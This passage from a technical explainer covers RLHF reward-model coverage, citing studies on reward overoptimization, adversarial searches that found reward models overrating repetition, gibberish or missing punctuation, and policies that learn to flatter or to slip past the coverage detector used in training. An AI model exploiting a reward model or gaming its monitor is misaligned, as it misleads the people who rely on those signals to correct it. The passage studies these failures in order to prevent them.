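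On three mathematics benchmarks, this guidance raised the standard models' accuracy in all 12 cases. For example, one model improved from 36% to 48% on MATH500. The reasoning models' accuracy fell in 8 of 9 cases, including a drop from 34% to 30% for Qwen3-8B on MinervaMath. In the ninth case, another reasoning model improved from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench.

Dontsov and colleagues then looked inside the reward model. A linear formula could predict the reward for reasoning models' steps fairly well from as early as the second layer, which suggests that the reward depended on superficial cues. For standard solutions, the formula could predict almost nothing from early layers. They also found 50 sparse-autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the reasoning models' outputs, and 40 of these responded to formatting, such as spacing and special characters.

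This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Dontsov and colleagues selected the 50 features because they distinguished the two kinds of text, so the features may not have influenced the rewards. They also studied only one reward model and could not inspect all of its training data, so they inferred the gap in coverage from the model's behavior.

Earlier work supports that inference. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, note that most process reward models learn from polished final responses, not from the thinking before them. They used four such models to score the thinking in 59,000 examples and select the best 1,000 for training a smaller model. The smaller model scored between 67.8% and 77.0% on MATH500, depending on which reward model chose the examples. It scored 68.4% with randomly chosen examples and 78.8% with human-curated ones. The strongest of the four reward models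 did slightly better when it scored only the final responses.

In 2023, few developers would have thought to withhold long, self-correcting passages of thinking, because few models wrote them. A classifier would probably have separated the new solutions from the old ones easily by their formatting, but that alone would not have shown whether the difference affected the rewards. A field test could have shown this, because it samples whatever current models write.

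## Collecting new judgments and keeping training inside coverage

Fresh labels show how well a reward model scores the current policy's responses. But training the policy on those scores changes its responses, so a coverage check done before training can soon become outdated.

### How training moves a policy out of coverage

In the flattery example, suppose the base model left the weight on flattery at 2. The original policy writes a fully flattering response 0.1% of the time and otherwise writes a plain one of the same accuracy and length. Reinforcement learning of strength β then multiplies the odds of a flattering response by e^(2β):

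| β | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 75% |

A check of 1,000 responses would find about one flattering response before training and about 290 at β = 3. If the base model had left the weight at −2, training would have removed flattery instead. Training therefore makes unsupported responses that happen to have high scores more common, including those the reward model overrates.

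In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this drift. They used next-token probabilities to classify responses from ordinary reinforcement learning as supported or unsupported, and the unsupported share grew during training. They then paired these responses with the original policy's and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Across three runs, the smaller reward model used in training agreed with the larger one on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported responses.

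### A schedule for repeating the check

It makes sense to run cheap checks often and expensive ones when something changes:

1. **Before training,** run the classifier test and set the thresholds for leverage and distance.
2. **At every saved checkpoint,** score 1,000 new responses. If the threshold flags 1% of judged inputs, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a flagged share of 2% is a clear change.
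3. **When the flagged share passes 2%,** pause training, repeat the classifier test on current responses, read some of the flagged ones and collect labels.
4. **After retraining the reward model,** recalculate the scores and thresholds, because the embeddings have changed.
5. **After release,** repeat the check every month on new prompts, since users change what they ask even if the policy stays the same.

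Checking every checkpoint matters because the change can be sudden. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a Mahalanobis test to track the share of responses that are far from the original policy's. The test uses the internal representation of a reward model trained with an information bottleneck, a penalty that grows with the amount of information the representation keeps about the text, so the model tends to keep only what helps predict human verdicts. When policies trained on ordinary reward models, the share of responses flagged by this test stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 had labeled most of the flagged responses as exploiting the reward model, for example by being repetitive or overcautious. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not a reliable sign of such responses.

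The bottleneck has a serious weakness for detecting gaps in coverage, because it encourages the network to discard features that never differ within a judged pair. If the network discards flattery, the share of outliers could stay near 1% while the policy becomes 75% flattering. A sharp rise in the share of outliers is a good reason to stop training, but developers should also measure leverage in features that record flattery.

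### Choosing which inputs to label

The most direct response to a flagged input is to ask people to judge it. Since labels are expensive, developers have to choose which flagged inputs to label. A common approach is to label the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. The alternative is to label those with the highest leverage.

Suppose a developer can buy 400 labels and has a large supply of three kinds of pair from the flattery example:

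| First response minus second | Predicted share preferring the first | Labels if chosen by closeness to a tie | Labels if chosen by leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy +1 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy +0.2, length −0.6 | 50% | 400 | 0 |
| Flattery +1 | 88% | 0 | 400 |

People split evenly on the second kind of pair, so each new batch of labels leaves the prediction near 50% and the method selects the same kind again. After 400 labels, the leverage of the flattery pair is still 1.00. If the developer instead chooses pairs by leverage, 400 labels reduce it to 1/√401 ≈ 0.05, which meets the threshold used earlier.

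Choosing near-ties for labeling can find a gap in coverage by luck. A pair that differs by +0.4 in accuracy and −0.6 in flattery also has a predicted share of 50%, so the method might select it at first. If people dislike flattery and its true weight is −2, 92% of them choose the first response. These labels move the prediction away from 50%, and the method goes back to selecting the contested pair.

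Closeness to a tie works well as a second criterion for choosing what to label, after leverage. The information that one label gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so when leverage is similar, a label on a near-tie gives about five times as much information as one at 95%.

Leverage is also high for harmless features that nobody has compared, such as spelling, so developers should remove these features before choosing pairs. They should also prioritize gaps that are common among target inputs or where mistakes would be serious.

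Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use an energy-based score to find unfamiliar examples that the reward model may have misjudged. They then get feedback on those examples from an oracle, a trusted source of verdicts, and use it to update both the policy and the reward model. The method improved the policy's results on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the reward model's results on RewardBench. Updating the reward model too is sensible, because a fixed one would keep rewarding the same mistakes. But if the energy is computed from the reward model's own scores, the selection depends on the overall level of those scores, which training on comparisons does not determine.

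### Why labels on current responses are worth more

Labels on the current policy's responses can also improve coverage without any special selection. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why for Direct Preference Optimization. They subtract the average features of a policy's responses to each prompt, which cancels everything the responses have in common. They then define the coverage number C as the smallest number that satisfies, in every direction,

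variance under the best policy ≤ C × variance under the policy that supplies the responses

A large C means poor coverage. For example, if flattery has a variance of 0.25 under the best policy and 0.001 under the current one, C is at least 250.

Each round of labels moves the policy closer to the best one. Its responses then vary more in the features that matter, so the next round is more informative. Suppose the goal is to estimate the weights to within ε, and R limits their size. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labels required are

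labels on the first policy's responses only: C/ε²

labels on each new policy's responses: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 1,000,000 and the second about 46,000.

According to the theory, each round needs labels in proportion to C(r)/r² to keep shrinking r, the distance between the current weights and the best ones. C(r) is the worst coverage number at that distance. With the paper's crude upper limit of e^(2r) for C(r), the ratio is about 881 at r = 5, 7 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that more labels may help early in training, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

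These results assume that the features are known, that rewards are linear in them, and that the judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The theory also considers only policies that reweight the first policy's responses, so a response with zero probability under the first policy keeps zero probability.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed design that keeps the largest leverage of any response low, so that the batch depends less on the policy's own responses. In theory, two rounds of labeling are then enough, and the number of labels required no longer depends on C. Calculating the design requires going through every prompt and its possible responses, so with long texts a developer would have to choose from a limited pool of candidates.

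### Optimizing a lower bound

Developers can prevent training from rewarding flagged responses until people have judged them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from fixed data, explain the theory behind this, called pessimism, with a choice among several actions. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can lead to a very poor choice if one action has few observations and a high estimate by chance. A pessimistic algorithm instead chooses the action with the highest lower confidence limit.

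For a reward model, the lower limit can come from Zhu and colleagues' result that the error in a reward difference is at most K × leverage, or from the lower end of a smoothness bound. Suppose K = 5, and compare two candidates with a reference response. Candidate A is more accurate than the reference by 0.5, so its estimated advantage is 1.5 and its leverage is 0.016. Candidate B is more flattering than the reference by 1, so its estimated advantage is 2 and its leverage is 1.

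| Candidate | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| B | 2.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |

Choosing by the estimate picks B, while pessimism picks A.

The same reasoning applies to whole policies, where the leverage is that of the average feature difference between a policy's responses and the reference responses. Let π be any policy we would like to match. Then

true advantage of the chosen policy ≥ its lower limit ≥ lower limit of π ≥ true advantage of π − 2K × leverage of π

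The middle step holds because the chosen policy has the highest lower limit. The last step holds because the estimate for π is at most K × leverage below its true advantage, and the lower limit subtracts the same amount again. Only the leverage of π appears in the result, so the judged data need to cover the differences between π's responses and the reference, but not those of every other policy. If A is the best candidate, the pessimistic choice is at most 2 × 5 × 0.016 = 0.16 worse than A.

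Jiang and Xie call this single-policy coverage. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate requires all-policy coverage, since any overrated candidate could win. All-policy coverage can be impossible in practice. Jiang and Xie describe a tree of decisions in which every path is a separate policy. The coverage number of the worst-covered policy is at least the number of paths, which grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

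The guarantee holds only if K is large enough and the features include everything that matters. It does not extend to matching a policy that the data do not cover, even if that policy is much better.

### Behavior-supported policy optimization

Dai and colleagues apply a similar idea to each token. Their reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next token, and they train that part on the judged responses while the reward model learns to score them. This gives a probability for every token given the text before it. In theory, a token is supported if this probability is above zero, but a neural network's estimates are never exactly zero, so they use a threshold of 0.0001. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens is unsupported.

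During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates the reward that each partial response is likely to lead to. For supported tokens, Dai and colleagues train this network in the usual way. After an unsupported token, they replace the training target with a fixed value below any possible reward, −15 in the main experiments. The policy then learns to avoid that token at that point. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the method finds the policy with the highest reward among those that use only supported tokens. Unlike this method, penalties for distance from the original policy or for ensemble disagreement also change the rewards of well-supported responses.

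In the main experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges and labeled 30,000 pairs. Three smaller reward models, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, learned from those labels and then trained a policy. With behavior-supported optimization, the score the large model gave the policy kept rising in all three settings, while most of the other methods caused overoptimization.

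A separate experiment used GPT-4o to imitate human judges. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original one:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported optimization | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The method also did best when Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but progress was slower at 0.001 and 0.0000001.

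These results are encouraging, but requiring support for each token is a much weaker condition than coverage. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of 0.01 each would all pass, although the probability of the whole phrase is 10^(−20). A policy can therefore write a new kind of flattery in ordinary words. Flattering words can also be well supported even if the two responses in each judged pair are always equally flattering. Dai and colleagues also point out that a prompt unlike the judged ones may have no supported responses.

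A distance penalty instead applies to whole responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* subtracts a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward and shows this is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the bottleneck's representation. With GPT-4 as the judge, adding the penalty when training Llama 3 won 43.6% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 17.9%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 25.8% and lost 20.8%.

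A penalty should not treat human disagreement as missing coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards both when an ensemble disagrees and when annotators do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated tasks with artificial annotators. For a language model, however, discounting for annotator disagreement would discourage responses that people are known to disagree about, as if nobody had judged those responses.

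### Searching for unfounded high scores

Developers can also look for gaps before a policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward is

first model's score − λ × second model's score

where λ is between 8 and 12. This applies only if the first model's score is above the average for the original policy's responses. Otherwise, the search policy gets a much lower reward. The researchers then keep only the responses on which the gap between the models is unusually large.

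The search found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the new response and the judge preferred the ordinary one. When humans were the judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%.

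Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, and total computing time tripled. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

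The method assumes that the unusual response is worse, without asking people to compare the two. If the 79% success rate held for the added pairs, the unusual response would be as good or better in about 210 of 1,000 pairs. The assumption is safe for gibberish but not for an unfamiliar kind of answer that people might like. At two minutes per pair, having people judge all 1,000 would take about 33 hours, which seems worthwhile. The search also depends on disagreement between reward models, so it misses any response that all of them overrate.

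### Good behavior outside coverage

Keeping a policy inside coverage can also prevent it from improving, because a better way to explain a proof or a more careful way to answer a medical question may be unlike anything in the judged data. Jiang and Xie note that pessimism keeps a policy close to existing data, whereas optimism, which favors high upper limits, encourages exploration.

Developers can use optimism to choose what to label, starting with the candidate that has the highest upper limit, and pessimism to choose what to reward, based on the lower limits. In the earlier table, candidate B has an upper limit of 7, so people should judge it first. Its lower limit is −3, so training should not reward it yet. Suppose 400 labels reduce B's leverage to 0.05 and K is still 5. If people like flattery as much as the model predicted, B's range becomes 1.75 to 2.25, entirely above A's, and training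 can now reward it. If the true weight on flattery is −2, B's range becomes −2.25 to −1.75, and the developer can rule it out.

Collecting new judgments takes time and money, and the policy does not improve much until the labels arrive. The delay and expense are reasonable for questions about medication. For restaurant recommendations, a developer might use a smaller penalty and correct mistakes later.

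### Policies that learn to look covered

Once a coverage score is part of the reward, training also favors responses that exploit the detector's weaknesses. If the detector recognizes flattery only by words such as "brilliant", a policy penalized for those words can still flatter in other ways. The share of flagged responses then falls, even though human feedback covers the responses no better than before.

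A low score from the detector used in training is therefore weak evidence. Dai and colleagues report that their method kept the number of unsupported tokens low throughout training, but the method penalizes those tokens. The rise in the larger reward model's score is better evidence, because the policy did not train on it.

Developers can keep a second detector out of training, preferably one that uses different features. Suppose both detectors flag 1% of responses at the start. If the first still flags 1% after training but the second flags 12%, the policy has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first. The second detector stops being useful if developers keep adjusting the training until it flags few responses too. Developers can also check by collecting new human labels on a random sample of responses, including unflagged ones.

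### When people have no settled judgment

People asked about an uncovered input may not already have a preference for the label to reveal. For example, many people have never considered whether an AI system should write in the voice of a user's dead parent. If an annotator chooses between a response that does this and one that declines, the choice may depend on the wording of the instructions or on which response comes first.

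Coverage scores cannot distinguish arbitrary answers from considered ones, because 400 of either kind reduce leverage equally. The input then counts as covered, and training can push the policy toward a preference that the labeling process created.

Asking the same people twice, some weeks apart, helps to distinguish an unsettled input from a contested one. In the table, people with a settled view choose the response they favor 95% of the time, and people without one choose at random:

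| Situation | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Two equal camps with opposite views | 90.5% | 50% |
| No settled judgment | 50% | 50% |

A single round of labels shows an even split in both of the last two rows. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, but they may just remember and repeat their first answer, so it helps to change the order and wording too. If 70% prefer the first response under one set of instructions and 40% under another, an average of 55% mostly reflects how many annotators saw each version.

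When people's answers to a question are unstable, more labels of the same kind will not settle it. The developer can give people relevant information and time to discuss the question, then ask again. If their answers are still unstable, someone has to decide what the system should do, or let each user choose. The developer should record this as a decision and keep it out of the judged data, where it would look like a measured preference.
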